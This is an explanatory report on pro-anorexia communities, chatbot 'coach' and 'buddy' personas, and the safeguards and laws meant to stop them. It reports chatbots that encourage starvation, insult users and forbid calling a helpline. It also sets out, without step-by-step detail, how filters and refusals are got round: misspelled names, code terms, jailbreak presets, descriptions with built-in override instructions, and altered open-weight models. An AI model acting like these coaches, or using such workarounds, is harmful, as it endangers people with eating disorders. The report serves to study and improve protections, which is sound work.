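# Pro-anorexia communities, chatbot coaches and the limits of refusal

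## Pro-anorexia communities, chatbots and refusals: the background

Anorexia nervosa is an eating disorder in which a person deliberately eats too little, intensely fears gaining weight and keeps trying to lose weight even when doing so is dangerous. Pro-anorexia (or "pro-ana") communities are online groups whose members encourage anorexia or treat it as a goal, often while giving one another real support. Some members have started to build chatbot "coaches", which are characters instructed to push users to eat less. Others share ways to get around the safeguards of mainstream assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *Character Flaws* (2025), a report by the network-mapping company Graphika, lists eating disorder communities among the early adopters of tools for building chatbot characters.

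The main safeguard in a mainstream assistant is the refusal, a reply that withholds what the user asked for. How much a refusal helps here depends on the illness, what the communities give their members, and which software the user is talking to.

### The illness and its dangers

Attia and Walsh (2026) set out the American Psychiatric Association's criteria for anorexia in *Anorexia Nervosa*, an entry in the MSD Manuals for clinicians. The person restricts food to the point of a significantly low body weight. They fear gaining weight, and either say so or act in ways that prevent it. They also misjudge their own body or deny that the illness is serious. Clinicians use "restriction" to mean deliberately eating too little as a symptom of an eating disorder. Some patients only restrict, sometimes with excessive exercise. A little under half also binge or purge (get rid of food or its effects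 after eating). Attia and Walsh put lifetime prevalence at roughly 1.5% of women and 0.1% of men, and say the illness usually begins in adolescence.

Starvation can damage nearly every organ, and disturbed heart rhythm can kill without warning. *Systematic Review and Meta‐Analysis of Mortality in Patients With Anorexia Nervosa* (Lai, Lai and colleagues, 2025) pooled 22 studies and found that patients died at about five times the rate of people of the same age and sex in the general population (a ratio of 5.06, 95% confidence interval 3.47 to 7.38). Suicide accounted for 21% of deaths and heart problems for 19%. The ratio for everyone with anorexia may well be lower, because most of the studies followed patients of specialist clinics, who are probably sicker than average, and the review excluded studies in which nobody died. *Mortality and hospital admissions in people with eating disorders*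 (2025), which used English primary care records, gives a hazard ratio of 3.49, a different measure that is not exactly comparable. By either measure, anorexia is among the deadliest psychiatric disorders.

Attia and Walsh estimate that half of patients treated for anorexia regain most or all of the lost weight, a quarter have intermediate results and may relapse, and a quarter do badly. But *Why Young People With Eating Disorder Symptoms Do Not Seek Help* (2025) cites estimates that only 13.6% to 23.3% of people with any eating disorder receive treatment, and that those who seek help wait 21 months on average for specialised care. Most people with an eating disorder are therefore unlikely to be getting answers to their questions about food from a clinician.

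### Restriction as a goal

Clinicians call a symptom "ego-syntonic" when the person experiences it as fitting who they are and what they want. An unwanted intrusive thought is the opposite. Anorexia is the standard example of an ego-syntonic illness, and the clearest evidence for this comes from asking patients what they get out of it.

Gregertsen, Mandy and Serpell (2017), in *The Egosyntonic Nature of Anorexia*, reviewed two studies of how people with anorexia see their illness. In one, 18 patients each wrote two letters to their anorexia, the first addressing it as a friend and the second as an enemy. In the other, Norwegian researchers interviewed 18 women. Both groups said anorexia gave them security, control and confidence, helped them avoid painful feelings, proved their mental strength, and let them show distress they could not put into words. Some of the letter-writers never mentioned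 looking attractive, so a reply debunking beauty ideals would not have addressed their reasons for valuing the illness.

In the letters to the enemy, by contrast, patients wrote that anorexia had cheated them, that they had lost friends and careers to it, and that they were tired of thinking about food. This seems to conflict with Attia and Walsh's unqualified statement that patients do not recognise the health risks. To reconcile the two, Gregertsen and colleagues suggest that a patient may know the dangers in the abstract but not believe that they apply to her, or not feel anything about them. They also report a survey of 233 women in which a stronger belief in the benefits of anorexia was linked to more severe illness, while awareness of its drawbacks was not. If that is right, a very ill user may already know most of what is in the standard health warnings that often accompany a chatbot's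 refusal.

People with an "ego-syntonic" disorder can still want help. In *Perspectives on barriers to treatment engagement of people with eating disorder symptoms*, a survey of people who had never had treatment, only 11 responses (about a fifth) gave attachment to the disorder as a reason for staying away. One came from a 17-year-old who feared that help would take the disorder from her. More often, the same person wants both to keep the illness and to lose it. A participant in *How well does Anorexia Nervosa fit with personal values?* wanted either to reach a healthy weight without the ordeal of getting there or to have an eating disorder without consequences.

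### What the communities offer

Pro-eating-disorder forums date back to the early 1990s. *‘You Are Not Alone, We’ve Got You’* (2024) says they usually contain message boards, blogs, dieting tips and galleries of "thinspiration" (images meant to inspire weight loss). The older sites often required passwords, but much of the activity has since moved to open social media.

In *ProAna Worlds*, Osler and Krueger (2021) argue that people stay in pro-anorexia communities for the company. Someone whose family watches every meal and whose doctors speak to her as a patient finds others there who share her vocabulary, take her seriously and don't need an explanation. Press coverage and medical commentary tend to treat these communities as instruction manuals, but Osler and Krueger point out that members stay long after they have learned the tips.

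*The complexities and contradictions of online eating disorder content* (Khatwa, Rees and colleagues, 2026) reviews 13 qualitative studies of people aged 11 to 25 with experience of disordered eating, almost all of them female. In 11 of the studies, participants described feeling isolated, lonely or misunderstood offline and finding relief online. But participants also learned ways to lose weight and hide symptoms, and they compared themselves with thinner members and concluded that they were not ill enough to deserve help. One study described participants going deeper into illness and attributed this to the anonymity, the extreme cases on display and the kindness of other visitors. Some of the caution came from members themselves. Bloggers worried about triggering an eating disorder in their readers. Human "Ana coaches" existed before automated ones and were already distrusted. In one study,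 users called them out in discussion threads, presumably as a warning.

Osler and Krueger also argue that these communities work as echo chambers. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen uses this term for groups that give members reasons to distrust outsiders, so that hearing disagreement strengthens their beliefs. When a parent or doctor urges a member to eat, the community already has an explanation (outsiders do not understand), and refusing becomes proof of discipline. Some network data supports this account. Lee (2024), in *How Online Echo Chambers Make Eating Disorders Worse*, describes how University of Southern California researchers analyzed millions of posts on X and found clusters of tens of thousands of users who replied to and reposted one another but had little contact with others. Clustering alone does not show distrust, though, and Osler and Krueger based their argument on other people's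 interviews and did not test it. If they are right, cutting someone off from such a site could strengthen her commitment, and a curt refusal from a chatbot might conceivably do the same.

Members of pro-anorexia communities may still want to recover. Gregertsen and colleagues describe a study of 14 people recruited through pro-anorexia sites because they wished to keep their disorder, yet one participant said she both wanted and did not want to recover. Khatwa and colleagues found people in recovery who went back to the sites looking for friendship, and others who alternated between heavy use and staying away. Many of the sites carry encouragement to recover next to encouragement to restrict. In *Safer for Whom?*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe the source of their test questions both as a pro-anorexia community and as a forum offering support to people affected by eating disorders,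 and both descriptions may be fair.

### How a persona chatbot works

A persona chatbot combines a language model, a written description of a character, and the history of the chat. The model is a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. The character's creator writes the description in ordinary prose, giving a name, a temperament, a manner of speaking and often some sample dialogue. Each time the user sends a message, the software joins the description, the chat history and the new message into one text, and the model generates the character's next reply. The software then adds the reply to the history.

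The creator of such a character usually only writes instructions and leaves the model itself unchanged, although people often call this "training". The work therefore takes minutes and needs no technical skill. A coach persona also inherits the tendencies of the model that runs it, including its refusals, so the same description can produce a cruel coach on one model and a polite refusal on another.

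A chat's history affects the model's replies as much as the description does. A model tends to continue a pattern, so a chat already full of harsh replies makes another harsh reply more likely. Because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, software commonly drops the oldest messages from a long conversation. This can remove a user's early mention of a diagnosis but leave in the instruction to be a strict coach.

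Most people meet these characters on companion platforms such as Character.AI, where users create, share and talk to them. Graphika also describes creators who share character descriptions as downloadable files, and users who connect these to a commercial model through its API, which lets outside software send text to the model and receive replies.

### Where a harmful exchange can be stopped

Platforms apply age rules to accounts. They may ask for a date of birth, check a document or estimate age from behaviour, then bar minors or give them a stricter version of the service. Users get around these rules by misstating their age or borrowing an account. The rules don't protect adults with anorexia, because they meet the age requirement.

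Search and name filters check characters' names and descriptions, and users' search terms, against a list of forbidden terms, and hide or delete matches. Creators respond with altered spellings, harmless-looking titles and lists of links on other sites, much as social media users did when platforms banned hashtags. The filters make a coach harder to find, but they have little effect on someone who already has the link or who writes a private character under a bland name.

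Developers train refusals into the model itself by showing it examples of requests to decline and rewarding it for declining them. The model learns a tendency to refuse rather than a fixed list of what to refuse, so its response can change with the wording of a request. A jailbreak exploits this by wording or framing a request so that the model answers what it would normally refuse. For instance, a user might present the request as fiction, or the character description might already contain an instruction to override refusals, so the user never has to type one. Role-play can weaken trained refusals even when nobody intends a jailbreak, because an instruction to stay in character as a merciless coach directly conflicts with the training to decline.

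Output checks come last. A separate program, usually a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), scans the reply before the user gets it and blocks or replaces anything over a threshold. Because it runs apart from the main model, a jailbreak that works on one may not work on the other. The check can miss harm that is expressed in slang or euphemism, or spread across many mildly approving messages, none of which would look alarming on its own.

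The safeguards a person meets depend on how they reach the model. Someone who uses a commercial model through its API skips the companion platform's age rules and filters but still faces the model's refusals and any checks its developer runs. Someone who runs an open-weight model at home, using parameters the developer has published for anyone to download, may face none of these. There is no account to link to an age, no catalogue to filter, and no output check unless the user installs one. The refusals usually come with the download because they are part of the parameters, but the user can train them away or download a copy that someone else has altered. The developer has no practical way to recall a downloaded model.

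This limits what refusals can do, though perhaps less than it first appears. Graphika found some people in the communities it studied running altered models on their own machines, as well as self-described novices who relied on advice and ready-made settings. A safeguard that stops only unskilled or half-hearted users may still stop many people, particularly in a group as ambivalent as this one.

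### The same question from different people

Each of these safeguards works on an account, a word or a stretch of text, but the danger of a question about food depends mostly on who is asking. Someone whose doctor has recommended weight loss and someone with anorexia can ask the same question about low-calorie dinners, and a competent answer may help one and harm the other. Attia and Walsh note that patients with anorexia study diets, collect recipes and cook elaborate meals for other people. Many of the questions they might ask a chatbot will therefore look like an interest in cooking.

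Wang and colleagues argue that refusal works poorly in this field. Refusing every question about food, exercise or appearance, known as over-refusal, would treat ordinary concerns as illness and deny people useful guidance. But an assistant that answers every such question will sometimes give a weight-loss plan to someone who is starving. The alternative is to detect implicit vulnerability, meaning signs of an eating disorder in the writing of someone who hasn't stated a diagnosis. These signs include guilt after a meal, dread of eating with others, and community slang for a target weight. Waiting for users to mention the illness will often fail, because someone who regards restricting food as a personal project has no particular reason to bring up a disorder when asking for help doing it.

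Even a correct guess about the person does not determine how to reply. In one of the studies that Khatwa and colleagues reviewed, a participant said she still had her teeth because of advice from a pro-eating-disorder site on limiting the damage from her symptoms.

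## What researchers observed in the communities that build coach bots

Most of the public evidence on how pro-anorexia communities make and share chatbots comes from Graphika's *Character Flaws*, which Cristina López G., Daniel Siegel and Erin McAweeney published on 5 March 2025. The report covers chatbot characters that portray sexualised minors, characters that promote eating disorders or self-harm, and characters with hateful or violent extremist views. Only about five of its 35 pages deal with eating disorders and self-harm, and some later coverage has applied findings about one group to another.

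### How Graphika gathered its evidence

The analysts searched five of the busiest character platforms (Character.AI and four competitors) for harmful characters that were active on 31 January 2025. They chose search terms to suit each platform and type of harm. They also chatted with some of the eating disorder characters, but not with the characters depicting sexualised minors.

To learn how people build characters, the researchers collected the 20,000 posts with the most engagement from each of eight subreddits (topic forums on Reddit), dated August 2024 to January 2025. All eight subreddits were about chatbots, not eating disorders. Software grouped the posts by similarity of meaning into five themes, including advice on building characters, recommendations of platforms with fewer restrictions, and ways to get past filters. The researchers also read archived threads from the anonymous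 message board 4chan and conversations on public servers of the chat service Discord.

To study the eating disorder communities, Graphika's analysts used a network map of X that the company had built by finding accounts that used relevant terms and grouping them by whom they followed. The map has clusters in several languages. The analysts searched its accounts for posts and links about making chatbots, and they also looked at Tumblr. Graphika does not report how many of the mapped accounts had posted about chatbots, so the share of the community that was interested is unknown.

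*Radicalized by Thinness*, a 2023 study of pro-anorexia communities on Twitter, provides some independent support for the map. It found that accounts identifying with eating disorder and self-harm subcultures formed a tight community, in which newcomers introduced themselves and asked for mutual followers. Graphika's analysts think this network was well established long before language models became popular.

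### The characters and the needs they seem to serve

"Buddy" characters encourage the user. They use the community's vocabulary, respond warmly to restriction and claim to be restricting too. When an analyst pretended to be fasting, one buddy replied with delight that it was fasting too. Another gave the community's meaning of a slang term without extra prompting.

A buddy mostly offers company, and it is available at any hour. This fits Osler and Krueger's argument that people stay in pro-anorexia communities more for the companionship than for the tips. A buddy also reproduces the cheerful side of the community. *Radicalized by Thinness* reports that introductions and threads of dieting tips were mainly joyful, while posts that mentioned eating disorders by name were angrier and sadder.

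Coach personas, by contrast, try to control and belittle the user. Graphika found that members discussed them more widely than the encouraging kind. One coach opened its chat by calling the analyst useless for failing to restrict. In CyberScoop's *Anorexia coaches, self-harm buddies and sexualized minors* (2025), Koustuv Saha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, says that people often value chatbots as a space free of judgement. This may explain the appeal of buddies, but people build coaches to be judged. Graphika explains the harshness as a form of enforcement. Someone who wants both to keep the illness and to lose it might well want an outside voice to overrule the part of her that wants to eat, though nobody has asked the builders whether this is their reason.

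Other characters deliver "meanspo" ("mean inspiration"), insults intended to motivate restriction. They often take the form of K-pop stars or thin women who bully the user, much like the images and videos that members already share. Meanspo written by people seems to have been milder than its reputation. In *Unveiling the "Toxic" World of #Meanspo*, Nova, Pfafman and colleagues analysed 752 posts from May 2020 that carried the tag on Twitter (now X) and found that more than 80% were not aggressive. A character written to insult people on command may therefore be harsher than what a member would have found by following the tag, and it certainly supplies insults more reliably. Graphika describes language that degrades fat people as divisive in the community, although some of the bots advertise it.

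The last type is the role-play partner, which makes the disorder part of a story. Graphika's examples include a "toxic" boyfriend who encourages the user not to eat as part of the romance, and celebrities who act as coaches or discover the user self-harming. The analysts suggest these characters, too, probably ease members' loneliness.

The types overlap in practice. One buddy told an analyst that it would send meanspo whenever the user was about to overeat. Cruelty is also too common in chatbot role-play to be a good way to identify a coach. Lee and Joseph (2025), in *A Large-Scale Analysis of Public-Facing, Community-Built Chatbots on Character.AI*, collected data on about three million characters and examined the opening messages of 2.1 million of them. The ten most used characters included a school bully who shoves the user. Two annotators who did not know the purpose of the study judged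 the user to be the less powerful party in 42.8% of the openings they read and the more powerful in 16.8%. A moderator who removed every character that belittles the user would also remove a lot of ordinary fiction.

It is also hard to tell from a description whether a character is harmful or comforting. Lee and Joseph found a "possibly alarming" cluster of characters who catch the user self-harming and then comfort them. Graphika classes similar scenes as harmful role-play. Whether such a character makes things worse probably depends on the conversation that follows.

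McAweeney told Teen Vogue, in remarks Graphika republished in May 2025, that her searches for eating disorder and self-harm terms also turned up bots that supported people, discouraged harmful behaviour or offered alternatives. Graphika's report left these bots out because it was about harms, so readers cannot tell from it what share of the eating disorder characters on these platforms promote the illness.

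### How members share bots and get round filters

Most of the discussions Graphika saw about making and using these characters were on X and Tumblr, and most concerned Character.AI. Members posted tips, links and screenshots of chats. One Tumblr user wrote a detailed guide to building an anorexia coach. On X, a member of the self-harm community posted a chat from another platform and described that platform as darker than Character.AI. Whatever the poster intended, others can learn from such a remark where safeguards may be weaker.

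Khatwa and colleagues found that experienced members have long passed on strategies to newcomers, and a guide to building a coach is another example. Lee and Joseph found that only a third of the characters they collected had a long description and only 4% had a full definition, the field where a creator can describe a personality at length. A typical character is little more than a name and an opening message, so a newcomer has little to learn before building one.

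Some members used general-purpose chatbots instead of a character platform. Graphika reproduces a post by a member of the eating disorder community on X who was using ChatGPT to produce restrictive meal plans, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has also found forum posts about using AI in this way. Graphika's analysts report that they "easily" produced coach-style abuse from general-purpose chatbots built on leading models. That one sentence is the report's most direct evidence about refusals in mainstream assistants. It does not name the models, describe the prompts or specify how often attempts failed, so it cannot be used to estimate a refusal rate. It also describes models from early 2025, which their developers have since replaced.

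Members and other character makers have several ways round the filters on names and searches:

- **Altered spellings.** Creators misspell a name and let the picture show who or what the character is. Graphika's example is a character based on an alleged murderer, but Futurism, whose reporters tested bots on Character.AI, came across an anorexia coach with a name of this kind.
- **Stand-in terms.** Creators use an innocent word or name that the community understands as code. Here Graphika does have an eating disorder example, in which a celebrity's name signals the subject.
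- **Outside catalogues.** Other websites index a platform's characters, and users can search there for terms that the platform itself may block. Graphika gives "eating disorder" as an example of such a term.

All of these are evidence about the weakness of filters and say little about refusals.

Coded language may also harm the people who use it. For *Exploring Adults’ Engagement with Suicide, Self-Harm, and Eating Disorder Content Online*, Preston-Jones and Bailey Wilson (2026) interviewed 30 adults on behalf of Ofcom, the British communications regulator. One interviewee said that having to avoid plain words makes people feel more isolated and ashamed, because they are trying to communicate but cannot say what is happening to them. This was one person's view of online platforms in general, but a filter on character names could plausibly have the same effect.

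### Who trades jailbreaks

Graphika's account of jailbreaks comes mainly from a different group, people who make characters for sexual role-play. On 4chan and related Discord servers, the analysts found users reselling API keys, which give access to commercial models. They also identified eight services on 4chan that help people get such access. Users swapped "presets", ready-made settings that can automatically attach a jailbreak to every message. They also ranked models by how well each handled erotic role-play, and had held weekly character-writing contests since 2021. The jailbreaks whose purpose Graphika describes were used for sexual content, and in several cases the characters were minors.

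Two general statements from Graphika suggest that the eating disorder communities may have borrowed some of these tactics. Its analysts write that every community they studied had some highly skilled users, and that most of the tactics they list would work for any kind of character. McAweeney later went further in remarks that Graphika republished, calling the community "the most sophisticated and sprawling" she had ever studied and judging that people had found effective ways around the safeguards. She has studied many online communities, so her impression deserves some weight, although Graphika sells this kind of monitoring to subscribers.

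The report supports these statements with no examples of eating disorder community members buying a key, loading a jailbreak preset or running an altered model. CyberScoop nevertheless described technically skilled members of communities that encourage eating disorders or self-harm as trading API keys and discussing jailbreaks. The reporter had interviewed Siegel, who may have told him more than the report contains. Equally, the reporter may have confused separate groups.

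The analysts could have missed some borrowing, because they looked for jailbreak talk mainly on forums about chatbots, where someone with an eating disorder could take part without mentioning it. A simpler explanation for the lack of examples is that members had little need of jailbreaks. The coaches on Character.AI insulted the analysts from the first message, and Graphika does not describe any jailbreak behind them. Sexual role-players may have needed jailbreaks more because developers guarded more strictly against sexual content, particularly where minors were involved. If this explanation is right, making models resist the jailbreaks that circulate on 4chan would do little about coach bots. Developers would first have to get their models to refuse requests for a coach that don't use a jailbreak.

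### The figure of over 10,000 bots

Graphika's count of more than 10,000 harmful bots, the best-known number in *Character Flaws*, refers to characters that were labelled as sexualised minors or took part in sexual role-play featuring minors, not to eating disorders. Almost all came from one site for sharing character files, where the analysts found 7,140 characters labelled as sexualised girls and around 4,000 more labelled as underage. They found just over 100 on the other four platforms combined.

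The confusion comes from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. CyberScoop reported the number correctly, but the database filed the article under a headline about at least 10,000 chatbots promoting eating disorders, self-harm and sexualised minors. Someone who reads only the headline will believe that thousands of anorexia coaches were in circulation.

Graphika's report gives no number for eating disorder and self-harm characters, the only category without one. For extremist characters, it reports that no platform had more than 50. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) refers to "dozens" of bots promoting anorexia on Character.AI, which may be about what a search would have turned up but is not a count. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, a 2026 study of young people on Character.AI, says the platform has more than 10 million user-made characters.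 Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how many of them promote eating disorders.

### What chat counts and public posts leave out

Graphika reports how many chats some of the bots had attracted. Two coaches on Character.AI had more than 3,000 and more than 5,000, and a meanspo character had more than 15,000. The median character in Lee and Joseph's data, collected over the six months before Graphika's search, had 373 chats, so these bots had roughly 8 to 40 times as many as a typical character. The gap may be even wider, because Lee and Joseph started from the creators featured on the front page and so may have collected too many popular characters. The eating disorder bots' audience was still small by the platform's standards. The most used character had 457 million chats, about 30,000 times as many as the meanspo character, and 1.6% of characters accounted for over 80% of all use.

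The chat counts don't show how many people were in that audience, because one person can start many chats with the same character. A chat may be a single message from a curious visitor or a journalist, or it may be months of daily conversation. The counts also exclude characters that the platform has deleted or that their creators keep private. Private coaches may well be more worrying, since their creators wrote them for their own use and moderators are unlikely to find them in a search.

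Public posts are also an incomplete record. In April 2026, the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, surveyed 2,670 people, most of whom had an eating disorder, about social media. Its report, *Social Media, Eating Disorders, and Self-Harm Risk* (2026), found that people whose symptoms had been triggered by social media were more than four times as likely as the others to have joined a private dieting or thinspiration group. Graphika's analysts looked only at public material, so they would not have seen what such groups shared. Many people also keep their chatbot use private. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, a 2026 survey, found that 19.2% of respondents had asked a chatbot for mental health advice and that 63.3% of those had told nobody. If people are that reluctant to mention asking for advice, those who post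 screenshots of an anorexia coach are probably an unusual minority of its users.

The posts and counts also don't show who the users are. Lee and Joseph cite web traffic data in which more than half of Character.AI's visitors were 24 or younger, but those data cover the whole platform. Coach bots' users could be mainly teenagers, adults who have been ill for years, or people who have dieted but never had an eating disorder. Age rules would affect only the teenagers.

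The effect on users is the largest unknown. A count of bots cannot support the claim in the Psychiatric Times commentary that Character.AI "causes the most harm". People who seek out an anorexia coach are likely to be ill already. The coach might make them worse, it might replace a human group that would have done the same, or they might stop using it after a day. Researchers would have to follow users over time to distinguish these outcomes, which Graphika did not set out to do.

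A coach may still add something to what members get from one another. NEDA surveyed people about what happens when someone posts about extreme dieting, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Peers most often treated the post as normal (22%), followed by discouraging the behaviour (18%), offering sources of support (16%) and ignoring the post (11%). Only 5% of responses openly encouraged the behaviour. The survey covered social media in general, and anyone could choose to take part, so the figures for pro-anorexia groups may be quite different. But at least some peers push back, whereas a coach persona encourages restriction every time because its creator wrote it to do so.

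### Observation since Graphika

Nobody appears to have repeated Graphika's search. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, still describes research on generative AI and eating disorders as "relatively small but emerging". Much of the newer work uses simulated conversations or older data. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) had simulated users with eating disorders talk to companion chatbots. In *Generative AI for eating disorders*, Yim, Yoo and colleagues (2026) compared AI replies with human ones, using 3,634 posts that members of Reddit's eating disorder communities had written before the pandemic. Both studies can show how a chatbot responds, but neither observed community members using one.

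Some of the people Preston-Jones and Bailey Wilson interviewed had deliberately looked for harmful material, and they named AI chatbots as well as search engines, forums and social media as places to find it. Some had used generative AI for ideas about how to hurt themselves. They also described getting past restrictions by asking indirectly. So at least a few people in distress work around safeguards, in ways that take persistence but no technical skill. In these accounts, though, people were using chatbots to look things up, which is different from returning each day to a character that insults them.

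The places where people share characters may also have shifted. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* describes young people using TikTok, which was not one of Graphika's main sources, to share characters they have made. Graphika's findings also describe January 2025, before Character.AI stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations that November, although its age checks were weak and young people reportedly still got in. Repeating the study could start to show whether teenagers who were using coach bots in January 2025 gave them up, lied about their age or moved to another service.

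## Reporters' tests of coach bots and the platforms' response

Two months before Graphika's search, reporters at Futurism, a technology news site, ran a similar but smaller test. They searched Character.AI for eating disorder characters, chatted with them from an account with its age set to 16, and published the bots' replies in November 2024. Character.AI has since deleted some of those bots, introduced a separate model for teenagers and barred under-18s from open-ended chat.

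### What the bots told a supposed 16-year-old

All of the bots were public, and the reporters found them with simple keyword searches. Character.AI's minimum age was 13, but a spokesperson told CBS News in December 2024 that users reported their own age.

One bot's profile presented it as an ordinary weight-loss coach. When it asked for the user's height, weight and target, the reporters described someone at the low end of the healthy range who wanted to become dangerously underweight. The bot approved of the target, warned that it would accept no excuses, and recommended eating far too little for a teenager while exercising hard every day. It had already held more than 13,900 chats, about 37 times the median Lee and Joseph found for characters on the platform.

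The reporters supplied the dangerous target in that chat, which may have led the bot on. A second coach, whose profile openly called it anorexic, began by demanding obedience. When the reporters again described a healthy weight, it told them without being led that the weight was too high. In another chat it encouraged the user to eat in secret.

Futurism also found characters that claimed to help. One was a virtual boyfriend advertised as specialising in support for people with eating disorders. When the reporters mentioned calling a helpline, it forbade them to, and it later told them that doctors know nothing about eating disorders. Other self-described experts gave diet advice and calorie limits instead of suggesting professional help. Some people who open these characters presumably want to get better, which makes the characters at least as worrying as the coaches. A moderator searching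 for pro-anorexia vocabulary would probably miss them because their profiles read like offers of support.

The reporters showed their transcripts to Kendrin Sonneville, who researches the prevention of eating disorders at the University of Michigan. She said that people who seek out such bots are probably at high risk already. She acknowledged that the effects of pro-anorexia messages from chatbots are not yet well studied, but said that exposure to such messages in older formats raises the risk of disordered eating. She expected the "dose" from a chatbot to be high, because the conversation continues and adapts to what the user wants to know.

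Alexis Conasan, a New York psychologist who treats eating disorders, also worried about well-meant bots. She said diet advice that suits most people can harm someone with an eating disorder.

### What a reporter's test can prove

The transcripts show that coach personas existed on a popular platform, that an account registered to a 16-year-old could open them, and that they gave dangerous advice at least once. They can't show how common such bots were, because Futurism does not report how many characters its reporters tried, or whether any refused or urged the user to eat. Reporters also have good reason to publish their most alarming chats. One chat with a coach also can't show how often other users would have got the same answer, since a language model's replies vary from one run to the next.

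Futurism does not report comparing the results with those from an adult's account, so it is unclear whether Character.AI treated teenagers more cautiously than adults. Any extra caution was clearly not enough.

Futurism does not describe using a jailbreak. Its reporters answered the coaches' questions and asked plain ones of their own, and the coaches responded in character. As in Graphika's chats, the safeguards failed against people who were not trying to defeat them, although the creators may have written a jailbreak into the characters' descriptions. Character.AI ran its characters on its own model, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024), so these failures are weak evidence about refusals in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

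### Deleted bots and their replacements

Character.AI replied to Futurism's questions through a crisis public-relations firm. It promised to remove any characters on Futurism's list that broke its rules, which already prohibited glorifying self-harm, including eating disorders. The company said that users created hundreds of thousands of characters a day and that its moderators policed them with the help of user reports and lists of blocked terms. It then deleted the two coaches and some of the other characters on the list but left the rest online. Similar coaches that the reporters had found also stayed online.

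The blocked terms evidently did not stop a public profile from explicitly describing its character as anorexic. The platform may have had a decent reason to allow the word, since people also use it when they write about characters in recovery.

Deleting a coach bot does little good, mainly because even a novice can make a replacement in minutes, as CyberScoop notes. The underlying model stays the same, so a creator who has kept the description can paste it into a new character and get much the same coach back. Moderators then have to find the new bot, and the people who want a coach have little reason to report it. Users create hundreds of thousands of characters a day, so even if only one in 100,000 were a coach, they would still add a few coaches daily. That ratio is invented, but it illustrates why removing the bots on a journalist's list makes so little difference.

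Later observations fit this. At the end of January 2025, about two months after the deletions, Graphika found coaches on Character.AI with thousands of chats. Common Sense Media, an American group that rates media and technology for families, reported in its April 2025 risk assessment of the platform that companions that a press article had exposed were gone, but similar ones were easy to find. The article may have been about other kinds of harm. These observations are from early 2025, so they don't show what a user of Character.AI or its rivals would find in late 2026.

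The platforms' existing rules already forbid coach personas, so stricter ones would not help much. A copy of Character.AI's guidelines from May 2026, published by the monitoring service ConductAtlas, prohibits promoting eating disorders, as well as extreme fitness content and body shaming. JanitorAI, a competitor, allows self-harm as a theme in serious stories but bans using self-harm or eating disorders to pressure or manipulate another user.

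Deleting coach bots does some good because old links stop working and newcomers who search may see fewer of them. But a model that refuses, or a check on its replies, can protect users of every character on the platform, including private and newly created ones. A change to the model could therefore matter more than many deletions.

### The teen model and the age limit

On 12 December 2024, Character.AI announced a separate model for teenagers, which it said it had designed to steer away from "sensitive or suggestive content", Axios reported. The platform would also, in certain cases, show a notice when it detected language about suicide or self-harm. Futurism's eating disorder test came before the new model, so it can't show whether that model would have refused to play a coach.

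Futurism's test of self-harm characters gave reason to doubt the detection system. Reporters told a bot that they couldn't stop cutting themselves, and no content warning or helpline notice appeared. A system that misses such a direct statement will probably do worse at detecting food restriction, which a user may describe as an achievement.

On 29 October 2025 the company went much further and announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, as Nolan reported in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (2025). Until the cut-off they could chat for up to two hours a day, and the company promised new age checks. Australia's eSafety Commissioner dates the cut-off to 25 November 2025. Kentucky's attorney general, in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), gives 24 November and cites a post the company published three days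 earlier. Teenagers can still use "Stories", a feature in which they set up scenarios for AI characters to act out.

The limit works only if the platform knows who is under 18. ParentsTogether, an American campaign group, said that Character.AI was verifying ages on children's existing accounts but not on new accounts whose users said they were adults. According to the Kentucky attorney general, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* reported in December 2025 that researchers had logged in with a fake age and clicked past a suicide-help message. The attorney general alleges that children can still get into open-ended chat by giving a false birthdate.

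Anyone who repeated Futurism's test and gave their age as 16 should now be unable to chat with a coach at all, though they might well succeed with an adult's birthdate. The change protects teenagers who give their real age far better than deleting characters does, because it blocks open-ended chat with every character at once. It does nothing for adults with anorexia, and teenagers who lie about their age may end up worse off than before, because the platform will treat them as adults and give them the adult model.

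### Duties under British and Californian law

The UK's Online Safety Act applies to many coach bots because it treats their output much like posts on a social network. Ofcom's *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024) explains that a site where users create chatbots and share them with others is a "user-to-user service", and that whatever those chatbots write is user-generated content. Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks* (2025) lists eating disorder content as "primary priority content", alongside pornography and material about suicide and self-harm. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, reads the Act as judging whether a chatbot's output is harmful to children as if a person had written it. On that reading, a coach bot's insults are treated like a member's pro-anorexia post.

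Platforms must assess these risks and take proportionate steps to reduce them. Ofcom's 2024 letter listed measures from its draft codes, including "highly effective age assurance" to keep children away from the most harmful content on platforms that allow such content. Another draft measure was a trained and well-resourced moderation team to protect children from harmful material. This may be more relevant to Character.AI because the company forbids the promotion of eating disorders. Ofcom can fine the company if it fails in its duties.

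The Act has gaps, though. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) says that a chatbot falls outside the Act if users can interact only with the chatbot, it doesn't search multiple websites or databases, and it can't generate pornography. Some one-to-one companion apps will meet all three conditions. A private coach on a regulated platform may also fall outside the Act, because Ofcom defines user-generated content as content that other users can encounter, and only the creator can encounter a private coach. The duties on primary priority content protect children but not adults with anorexia.

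The Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity, tried to use the Act by writing to Ofcom about Meta's chatbots after the July 2025 deadline for assessing risks to children. Meta had announced interim changes that were expected to stop its chatbots from engaging with teenagers on topics including disordered eating. The charity argued that Meta should have dealt with foreseeable risks before the press exposed them. The British government has since planned further rules. In DSIT's *June progress statement*, a 2026 letter from the technology secretary to Ofcom, it promised to ban chatbots from offering sexually explicit content to under-18s, though this ban would not cover a coach bot that produces no sexual content.

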